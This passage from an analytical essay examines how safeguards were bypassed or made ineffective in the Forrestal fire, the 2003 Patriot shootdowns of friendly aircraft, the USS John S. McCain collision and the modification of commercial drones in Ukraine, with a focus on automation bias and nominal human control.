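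Modern bombs resisted fire, and loading the old type removed that safety feature while operations continued. Unlike the early connection of the plugs, this was a decision by the officer with the authority to make it, after his staff had described the danger. It may also have caused more deaths. Beling told the investigators that his crew had needed only three minutes to control the fire. He had an interest in defending his crew, but In Compliance Magazine also concludes that they could have controlled it in two or three minutes if the bombs had been standard.

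### The dispute over blame

Massey's investigation cleared Beling. It found errors in the safety checks on the rocket, according to Naval History and Heritage Command, but held nobody aboard directly responsible and recommended no disciplinary action. It listed poor and outdated documentation of weapons and procedures, "evident at all levels of command", as a contributing cause. Admiral Ephraim Holmes, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, disagreed and attached a letter of reprimand for Beling to the report. Moorer ordered him to remove it. Beling became a rear admiral, but a later head of the Navy, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, cancelled his orders to command a carrier group.

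Holmes had some grounds, since the investigators themselves said that Beling knew of the Zuni's history of problems and should have done more to confirm that the crew was following procedure. Yet a captain with some 5,400 people aboard depends on his officers to tell him when they change a rule, and Beling had consistently put deck safety ahead of speed in his messages to the crew. The investigation's verdict on the plugs seems fair. Beling is easier to criticise for using the bombs, because he knew they were dangerous, although the Navy had left him a choice between using them and cancelling the strike.

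### The lesson for today's sailors

Naval Safety Command now lists five issues behind the accident. The rocket launcher had design flaws. Time pressure in combat led to waivers and improvised changes to procedure. People communicated those changes badly and did not involve the chain of command. The old bombs were dangerously unstable, and the crew lacked firefighting training and equipment.

The same document ends with a lesson for sailors, that the fire showed how a robust system of controls "can be defeated by individual Sailor's procedural non-compliance". This does not match its list of issues. None of the five is an individual's disobedience, and two concern changes that a group had made to the rules. Whoever connected Bangert's plug early was following the changed procedure. Removing the pin early would have broken even the relaxed rule, so the lesson may apply to the pin if Wilson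 did pull it. But other crews also removed pins early during large strikes, and Russell's tests suggest that leaving the pin in might not have stopped the rocket.

The Command emphasises compliance, perhaps because each sailor can control it. But when Bangert questioned the early connection, his crew told him it was approved. He would have needed to know who had approved it. *Fire Aboard Ship* (Collins, 2017), an article for the Navy's own magazine, fits the evidence better. It describes mistakes that people could probably have prevented individually but that together made disaster seem almost inevitable.

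After the fire, the Navy set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board to independently review whether munitions were safe before they entered the fleet. An October 1966 fire on the carrier Oriskany, which was started by a flare and killed 44 men, also prompted the decision. Such a review could find a launcher switch that shorts or a bomb that explodes too soon in a fire, but it is less likely to catch a ship's officers changing a procedure during a deployment unless someone reports the change.

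Stewart finds that the Navy carried out most of the two inquiries' firefighting and damage-control recommendations. Better training and equipment met little opposition, but proposals that clashed with the Navy's culture and personnel practices failed. In January 1969, hot exhaust from a badly placed aircraft starter set off another Zuni rocket on the carrier Enterprise, and 28 men died. The pin and the plug guarded only against stray current, so neither could have prevented this accident. Cox credits the lessons of Forrestal and the absence of old bombs with helping the crew contain the fire sooner.

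## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Unlike the rocket firing on Forrestal, these launches did not happen because physical barriers had failed or been abandoned. The crews broke no interlock, and a person still had the formal power to stop each launch. However, mode settings, time pressure and the crews' trust in the computer had made that human check ineffective.

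### What the computer decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station in the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF signal. IFF ("identification friend or foe") is a coded radio signal that a transponder in a friendly aircraft answers. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it normally controls permission to fire.

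John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a launch can go ahead while the operator hesitates. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

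*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls these two arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon system when it is in automatic mode.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because such engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army became confident in the mode because of its apparent success against Scuds. The change resembles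 normalisation of deviance, although the Army made it openly.

In 2003, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but their crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

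The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The object was a descending Tornado. It met the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

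The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal, known as Mode 4, and the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had found its IFF working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the IFF off. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the airmen could not use them without knowing about the fault.

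Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

A fuze stays safe if it senses no launch, but the Patriot computer treated the lack of an identification reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A failed power supply in a friendly aircraft therefore made the battery more likely to fire at it.

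The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

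A US Central Command investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement when they fired. The British board agreed that they had complied with the rules but listed the rules among the causes.

Scharre argues that having a person authorise each engagement is a natural fail-safe. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

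### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted each target checked a second time. Standby was an improvised compensating control for a mode that gave operators few other chances to intervene.

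On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command post also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the supposed missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Because the units were in good contact, each report made the others more confident in the mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had too little contact with other units.

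The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and White was killed. The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

Hawley's account has some independent support. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) described much the same sequence ten months before Central Command released its summary. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shooting and relied on unnamed sources for it. They told him that an officer ordered the launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch of two missiles.

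The Washington Post, citing Central Command's summary, reports instead that the command post ordered the launch. The summary may describe the order's effect rather than the director's intention. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could not reconstruct events precisely. The account of the launchers is credible, but only Hawley describes the director's intention, so it is less certain.

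If Hawley is right, the director removed a safeguard without realising what it was preventing. This was easy to do because, under the improvised arrangement, preparing a launcher also permitted it to fire. A separate control for permission would have let him prepare the launcher without permitting it to fire.

The sources also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command says that operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and in 2007 Hawley also described it as a misclassified aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had caused a false track and that there was no missile. The type of Patriot missile fired uses its own seeker to steer at the end of its flight. In Hawley's later account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft nearby.

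Hawley, Riggs and The Washington Post do not report whether White's IFF was working. A reply from his aircraft might not have removed the missile symbol if the track was false, because a false track has no transponder. Interference could also explain why two batteries agreed. If it affected both radars, the second report was not independent evidence.

Riggs's sources said that soldiers could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but time was again short, and the launchers fired before the soldiers could check.

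According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. However, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report, states that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not describe the violations, so Hawley's defence of the crews may be incomplete.

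### Trained to trust the system

Hawley attributes much of the problem to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias monitor a system poorly and accept its recommendations without enough thought. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

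Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and observed Patriot training. They found that prewar tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information had not reached the training courses or operating procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors and never tested whether they could. It taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

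Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Patriot shootings among its four cases, links military accidents to the way armed forces acquire and develop software. One way this happens, according to Hawley, is that programmes fix their requirements early and leave most testing until near the end, when engineers have little freedom to change the design.

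An internal Army report quoted by Riggs says that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but units in Kuwait did not hear about them. In Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post and shout at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

The number of aircraft in the sky made even rare errors dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been

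41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000

chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistakes. No unit saw every flight, so the true number of chances was smaller, but the Board also put it in the millions.

Only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, and every real missile also produced a symbol, a missile symbol would have been correct in

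9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4 per cent

of cases. Crews trained to trust the symbol had learned almost the opposite of what the odds suggested.

The same figures also limit what automation bias can explain. If crews saw hundreds of false tracks and fired on only two friendly aircraft, they must have doubted or ignored nearly all of the tracks. Many may have been easy to recognise as false, but Riggs's sources said the one on 2 April looked unusually convincing. The crews had also heard intelligence briefings that predicted chemical attacks near Karbala, so they had reasons to fear waiting that were unrelated to the computer.

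Riggs, citing unnamed sources, reports two other incidents that suggest extra time or recent experience could restore a crew's judgement. On the night White died, the F/A-18 leading his flight also appeared as a missile to a battery about 100 miles farther south. Officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the battery that had been the supposed target on 2 April saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

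### Repairs and their cost

After the second shooting, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

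The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe), which had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. The Board thought a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

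The Army changed its command arrangements and software, and began training crews to question the computer's classifications. In a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team still saw simulated shootings of friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents continued in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for. He also thought the Army still trained crews too briefly and moved them to other jobs before they became experts.

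In 2004, Hawley's team recommended making human supervision effective. By 2017, he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are poor at watching for rare failures and then suddenly taking over.

### Nominal human control

Human control is nominal when a person has the formal power to decide or intervene but cannot use it well. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but according to Hawley nobody had clearly defined the term. Officials could claim to meet the requirement by having "a warm body" at the console. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

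In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) find that human control has also eroded in air defence systems other than Patriot. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems from around the world and examined in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The systems work too fast for operators to deliberate, and each newly automated function leaves people less to decide.

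They also argue that years of operating this way have led states to accept a smaller human role as normal, without openly deciding to. This resembles normalisation of deviance, except that there was often no clear rule to depart from.

The catalogue shows that such features are widespread, but the evidence of failure comes from systems chosen because they had failed. That evidence cannot show how often operators catch a computer's error, because there is rarely an inquiry when an operator prevents a shootdown. Bode and Watts support new international law on autonomous weapons, but their conclusion about Patriot is hard to dismiss because Hawley and the Defense Science Board had reached similar ones from inside the American defence establishment.

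Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of a targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's judgement. They should also be able to abort an attack. Patriot operators could do so in 2003, but the three conditions were often not met. The Army had not taught crews about known classification errors, the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a full view of the airspace, and the tactical director may not have understood what his order would do.

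Better training and communications could have met the first two conditions, but operators also need time to check a target. Officers at the southern battery had time to check the second F/A-18 because they were farther from the apparent threat. A crew facing a real ballistic missile may have only seconds, and Hawley accepts that operators who insist on checking every target could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

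## The steering system of USS John S. McCain, 2017

Commander Alfredo Sanchez, captain of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain, had come to distrust the ship's computerized steering system, and he often ran it in a simpler mode that lacked one of its safeguards. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, in the crowded Singapore Strait, his crew lost track of which station was steering. The destroyer turned left into the path of the Alnic MC, a tanker bound for Singapore.

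Ten sailors died and 48 were hurt, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The steering gear had worked throughout.

### Five places to steer from

In 2016 technicians replaced the destroyer's traditional controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, made by Northrop Grumman. Sailors still had a wheel, but they set the speed on touch screens. The Navy wanted the system partly to reduce the number of people needed on the bridge.

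*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, describes the ship's steering system. The crew could steer from four stations on the bridge or from a fifth near the stern, called aft steering. The usual mode was "computer-assisted manual", in which a sailor steered with the wheel or the screen and a computer processed the order. In "backup manual", orders from the wheel went through analogue circuits instead of the steering computer.

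The modes also differed in how steering passed from one station to another. In computer-assisted manual mode, control moved only after two sailors acted, one at each station. Backup manual mode removed this interlock, so any station could take the steering without any action at the station that had it. The Board wrote that this mode "allowed for an unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

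The designers dropped the two-person rule for transferring steering control so that sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for permission if an attack destroyed the bridge, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica. But sailors in aft steering could also take control just by pressing an override button, so dropping the rule between the helm and the lee helm, a station right beside it, added little protection against the loss of the bridge.

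### Why the captain chose backup manual

Sanchez ordered backup manual mode at 4:36 a.m., about 45 minutes before the trouble began. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), he told the Board's investigators that the mode provided a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the bridge console, and said, "We were more comfortable in that configuration". He added that captains of other ships had told him they also preferred it in certain situations. Written guidance named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode, but backup manual was common on McCain and similarly equipped ships.

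Miller and colleagues, who read a confidential Navy report and interview transcripts, put more weight on distrust of the system. By March 2017 the ship's engineers were calling it "unstable". In August it issued alerts 63 times, about three a day, most of them related to steering and quickly fixed. The crew usually responded by rebooting. Senior officers had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board, and Sanchez was taking the ship to Singapore, where programmers were waiting to check the system. At about 4:35 that morning the system gave another false alarm, and Sanchez changed modes within the next minute.

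The Board also heard about recent steering alarms but described them as minor, and Sanchez did not cite them to explain his choice. He told investigators that the crew had been comfortable with backup manual since the sea trial after installation, which took place before most of the alarms. He therefore seems to have preferred that mode from the start, as other captains did, and to have preferred it more strongly after months of nuisance activations. The timing of the last alarm suggests that distrust played some part that morning, although the Navy's published timeline records only his order.

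Sanchez wanted backup mode for its more direct link to the rudder. The mode also let any station take the steering, but there is no sign that he wanted or knew about that. Miller and colleagues write that the danger was not clear to him or even to the Navy. The manual aboard was three years out of date. The Navy's technical manual does not fully explain how to divide steering and speed control between stations in backup mode, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*.

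The manufacturer had supplied this bypass, and captains used it openly. McCain's crew had removed a safeguard by choosing a setting whose name, if anything, suggested extra protection, whereas gun crews at Jutland could see an open magazine door and the Army's generator lit a lamp when battleshort was on.

### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

At 5:19 Sanchez noticed that his helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold course and adjust speed at the same time. Bordeaux had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship only six times. He had taken the wheel so that another sailor could get a meal. Sanchez ordered him to keep steering while the sailor at the lee helm took over the throttles. The officers had not planned this change, and Bordeaux could remember practising it only once or twice.

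The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* records what followed second by second. At 5:20:39 steering control moved to the lee helm, though nobody had ordered it. Control of the left propeller shaft moved there eight seconds later, but Sanchez had wanted both shafts transferred. Bordeaux had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against a current. The steering transfer returned the rudder to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. Bordeaux turned the wheel, saw no response and reported a loss of steering when the tanker was 582 yards away.

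Investigators never established who had transferred steering control between stations. Miller and colleagues report that Bordeaux and the lee helmsman both denied touching a control that could have done it, as did the petty officer supervising them. The system's digital logs showed no malfunction, so the Navy concluded that one of the sailors must have made the transfer. The Board thought it had probably come from the lee helm. Each screen displayed the name of the station in control, but in a small box, in green text not much larger than ordinary print.

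The crew responded as if the steering had broken. They switched to the standby steering units, which could not help because nothing had failed, and sent sailors to aft steering. The first arrived almost a minute after Bordeaux's report.

The emergency also interrupted the transfer of the throttles. The supervisor had moved control of the left shaft to the lee helm but then had to announce the loss of steering over the intercom, and control of the right shaft did not follow until 5:22:04. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that moving the throttles between stations unlinked them, so each controlled only its own shaft until someone linked them again. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them, but the Navy and the Board found that the shafts were still operating separately.

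When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left propeller. The right one went on driving the ship at nearly 20 knots for more than a minute. The Navy's headings show the effect. Between 5:21 and 5:22 the ship turned about 12 degrees, or 0.21 degrees a second. From 5:22:04 until the crew matched the throttles at 5:23:24, its heading went from 216.1 to 182.8 degrees, a rate of

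(216.1 − 182.8) / 80 ≈ 0.42 degrees a second.

The ship was now turning twice as fast. The Board also found that the uneven thrust had sped up the turn. The Bureau attributes the unlinked throttles to the transfer between stations rather than to the steering mode, so backup manual mode explains the start of the turn better than its sharpness.

Aft steering took control at 5:23:01, the helm took it back 15 seconds later, and aft steering regained it at 5:23:27, the fifth transfer in under three minutes. The rudder was then 33 degrees to the left, which the Bureau attributes to a steering test by the sailors aft and the Board calls inadvertent. Those sailors then applied right rudder and had almost stopped the turn by 5:23:44. Fourteen seconds later, the tanker's bow tore a 28-foot hole in the destroyer's left side. A sleeping compartment below the waterline probably flooded in less than a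 minute, and two of the twelve sailors in it escaped.

### The override button

The crew could have ended the confusion almost at once by pressing the emergency override to manual, a red button at the helm that took the steering back from every other station. According to the Board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the crew would have regained control and probably avoided the collision if someone had pressed it when Bordeaux reported the loss of steering.

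Many sailors wrongly believed that the button sent the steering aft. The Officer of the Deck, who was responsible for the ship's safety and navigation, didn't use it for a different reason. According to Paradies (2019), a summary of the Board's report on a root-cause analysis website, she thought the steering was already in manual mode and that the crew could skip that step. She was right about the helm, but the lee helm had taken the steering in computer-assisted mode. The captain's choice of backup manual had made an accidental transfer possible and also made pressing the button seem unnecessary.

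After weeks of steering faults and false alarms, a report of lost steering was probably easy to believe, and nobody on the bridge checked it. Sanchez and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering controls while the throttles were turning the ship.

Computer-assisted mode might not have prevented the first mistake. Bordeaux would have had to accept the transfer of steering, but he was expecting to hand over the throttles and might have accepted the wrong request. The Board found that the watch, and the lee helmsman in particular, was acutely fatigued. Two tired sailors carrying out an unfamiliar procedure could not serve as independent checks on each other. Still, a request on his screen would have given Bordeaux a clue to where the steering had gone.

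A larger and more experienced team could have served as a compensating control. The Navy normally posts one for narrow channels, and Sanchez's navigator, operations officer and second-in-command all advised him to call the team early. He scheduled it for 6:00 to give his sailors another hour of rest. According to the Navy's report, a collision would have been unlikely if he had taken their advice.

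### Who was at fault

The Board found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that sailors could do it. The chief petty officer responsible for that training told a court that he had received at most an hour's instruction. The lee helmsman and the supervisor had come from a cruiser that did not have the system.

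The Navy's 2017 report concentrated on the crew's mistakes, as Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) points out, and called a captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute". It mentioned that backup manual mode let other stations take the steering, but listed this under training. The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did the chief petty officer.

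Sanchez deserves criticism for delaying the larger team and for rearranging the controls so close to other ships. He is much less to blame for choosing backup manual, because he could hardly weigh the loss of a safeguard that his instructions did not explain. Miller and colleagues quote Navy investigators as finding that nobody had "clearly communicated" the system's known vulnerabilities to the crews who used it.

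### What the Navy changed

After the collision the Navy sent instructions to all its destroyers, warning that crews could transfer control by accident or lose track of which station had it. The instructions also required captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same division, but in heavy traffic and with a crew that had barely practised it. In 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews knew how to transfer control. A later training sheet, Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, covers perceived steering failures as well as real ones.

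The Board recommended that the Navy issue permanent guidance telling crews of these destroyers to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. This would keep the two-person transfer in normal use, but it would require captains to rely on functions that Sanchez and two fellow captains had considered too complex for crowded waters. Unless the Navy also dealt with the false alarms and complicated screens, captains would still have a reason to switch to backup manual.

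The most visible change was a return to physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that these were the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews. He called the destroyers' controls "overly complex" and an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020. As of the end of 2019, it intended to refit 32 destroyers over seven years and to simplify their touch screens.

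Physical throttles address the mistake that made the turn sharper. They give the operator immediate feedback by touch and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, according to the Board's report, as quoted by Task & Purpose. They do not prevent one station from taking control of steering from another. On a ship that still has backup manual mode, preventing this depends on the captain not selecting that mode, which is only a procedural control.

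## Drones in the war in Ukraine, since 2022

In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have removed safeguards from commercial camera drones whose maker refused to help with any military use. They have also armed drones with improvised munitions. Ukrainian units have adopted software that completes an attack after the pilot loses the radio link.

Good evidence shows that both armies altered commercial drones, but not how many they altered. Reports of crews killed by their own munitions are few and hard to verify. The self-guiding drones exist, but most claims about how well they work come from people with a stake in the drones or from a single study.

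### A signal that gave away the pilot

Both armies use the Mavic, a small four-rotor drone made by DJI of Shenzhen, China, for reconnaissance. Two of its safety features caused trouble in the war. The first, geofencing, is a software limit that keeps the drone out of places such as airports. The second broadcasts the positions of the drone and its operator, so that anyone guarding protected airspace can find the operator with a DJI receiver called AeroScope.

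Troops can use the same receiver to find targets on a battlefield. A spokesman for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit told C4ISRNET (2022), an American defence news site, that Russian forces could locate the unit's drone operators within five or six minutes, and then fired artillery or rockets at them.

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, publicly asked DJI to block products that he said were helping Russia kill Ukrainians. DJI replied that the signal its drones broadcast, which includes the pilot's location, "cannot be turned off". According to C4ISRNET, researchers had shown in 2018 that it could be turned off. DroneXL (2022), a drone news site, reports that DJI had also claimed to encrypt the signal, and withdrew the claim after a security researcher disproved it. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and in Saarbrücken likewise found that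 practically anyone could read the pilot's location.

In early May 2022, programmers released software that turned off the broadcast. An officer in Ukraine's 68th Jager Brigade heard about it from a friend in another drone unit, and other units used different programs to do the same thing. This looks like a locally tolerated bypass, since soldiers passed it on among themselves and their superiors had little reason to object because a government minister had already complained about the broadcast.

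DJI called Fedorov's accusation "complete nonsense" but offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing the country. DJI (2022) stated that it made products only for civilian use and had refused to enable modifications for military use. In late April it suspended sales in both countries (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). From about June, according to a drone researcher and the brigade officer, it produced drones whose operators could switch off the broadcast only by hacking them.

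Some drone users had feared this. Two months earlier, DroneXL (2022) had warned that Russia might ask China to make DJI declare all of Ukraine a no-fly zone, as the company had once done in Syria. A Russian firm sold the most effective way to bypass such a zone and for a time offered it free to Ukrainians. A foreign company that can extend flight limits by software update has some say over whether an army can fly its drones, so soldiers who removed those limits were protecting their army's command authority as well as themselves.

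### How many drones Russia altered

Russian volunteers offered the same kind of modification as a large-scale service. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes a group called Russian Hackers for the Front, which released modified DJI software known as "1001" in the summer of 2023. The software hides the operator, lifts the limits on height, distance and location, and helps the drone fly when an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals. Unlike a battleshort, this bypass cannot be switched off, because an altered drone cannot be returned to its factory settings.

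The group claimed more than 90,000 altered drones by early August 2024. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, doubted this, and nobody could check it independently, according to DroneXL (2024). Later claims rose from 100,000 on 16 August 2024 to 200,000 on 2 March 2025, and to 250,000 at the end of that May. Shakirov considers the figures plausible because the work was spread over more than 400 service centres. The increase between August and March comes to

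100,000 / 198 ≈ 505 drones a day,

or little more than one for each centre. That makes the total feasible, but it does not confirm that the centres did the work. Robotics Press' *What is the impact of China's DJI Mavic drones at the front* relays a 2026 claim by Russian military bloggers of more than 400,000, which is weaker still. Even an accurate total would count every drone ever altered, including the many that have since crashed or been shot down.

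No comparable figure exists for altered drones on the Ukrainian side. In 2023 Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said that Ukraine was buying up to 60 per cent of the world's Mavic production, according to RBC-Ukraine. Mezha's *The end of the DJI Mavic 3 era* puts the number of Mavic 3s in Ukrainian service in the hundreds of thousands. Both figures cover drones Ukraine acquired, and an unknown share of them still had the maker's limits.

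In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into the servers that distributed the Russian service's software, displayed false messages on the service centres' terminals and shut the system down. The developers told the centres to disconnect their terminals but called the risk of malicious code in the software "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Shakirov observes that such military improvisations create dependencies that attackers may understand better than defenders do.

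In March 2026 a Russian manufacturer told the state news agency TASS that an enemy had broken into the servers twice in six months, and that flying Mavics had become dangerous because one function could show the operator on a map. The manufacturer had a reason to alarm customers, because it was promoting its own replacement for the Mavic (TASS, *Новейший дрон для разведки «Сварог-5» апробируют в мае в зоне СВО*). If the claim is true, soldiers who believed they had hidden themselves were exposed again and could not tell from the drone itself.

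### The case for removing the limits

DJI designed its drones' geofencing and position broadcasts for civilian airspace. Geofencing around airports protects airliners, and broadcasting the operator's position lets police find reckless hobbyists. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the invasion, so near the front these features protected hardly anyone they were meant to protect. The broadcast could also get a crew killed by revealing the operator's position, so it would be hard to tell an operator within range of Russian artillery to leave it on.

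In January 2025, DJI announced that it would stop blocking drone flights in restricted zones in the United States and leave operators responsible for staying out of them, according to Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*. American operators fly in peacetime and still answer to the police and aviation authorities, but the decision makes it harder to argue that the block was essential.

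Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, wrote in August 2023 that the Russian software also disabled the function that alerts a drone's pilot to crewed aircraft nearby, as Focus.ua's *Росіяни зняли обмеження з китайських дронів Mavic 3* reports. Soldiers did not need this warning removed, and it could still be useful in a war in which both armies fly helicopters at low level. Beskrestnov admired the modification and hoped Ukrainians would soon capture an altered drone and copy its software.

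The number of lives the changes saved is unknown. C4ISRNET could not establish how many operators Russia had found with AeroScope, and an instructor it quoted blamed heavy early casualties on poor precautions. Crews also had other ways to protect themselves. In PetaPixel's *Ukrainians Say Russia is Still Tracking Their Drones with DJI AeroScope* (2022), a Ukrainian pilot describes changing tactics to avoid being tracked.

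A drone designed for soldiers would not need this bypass. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a Ukrainian equivalent of the Mavic with the same camera and a longer range, according to DroneXL (2026). But the ministry also ordered a record number of Mavics and similar commercial drones in January and February, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has contracted a record volume* (2026).

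### Improvised munitions and their crews

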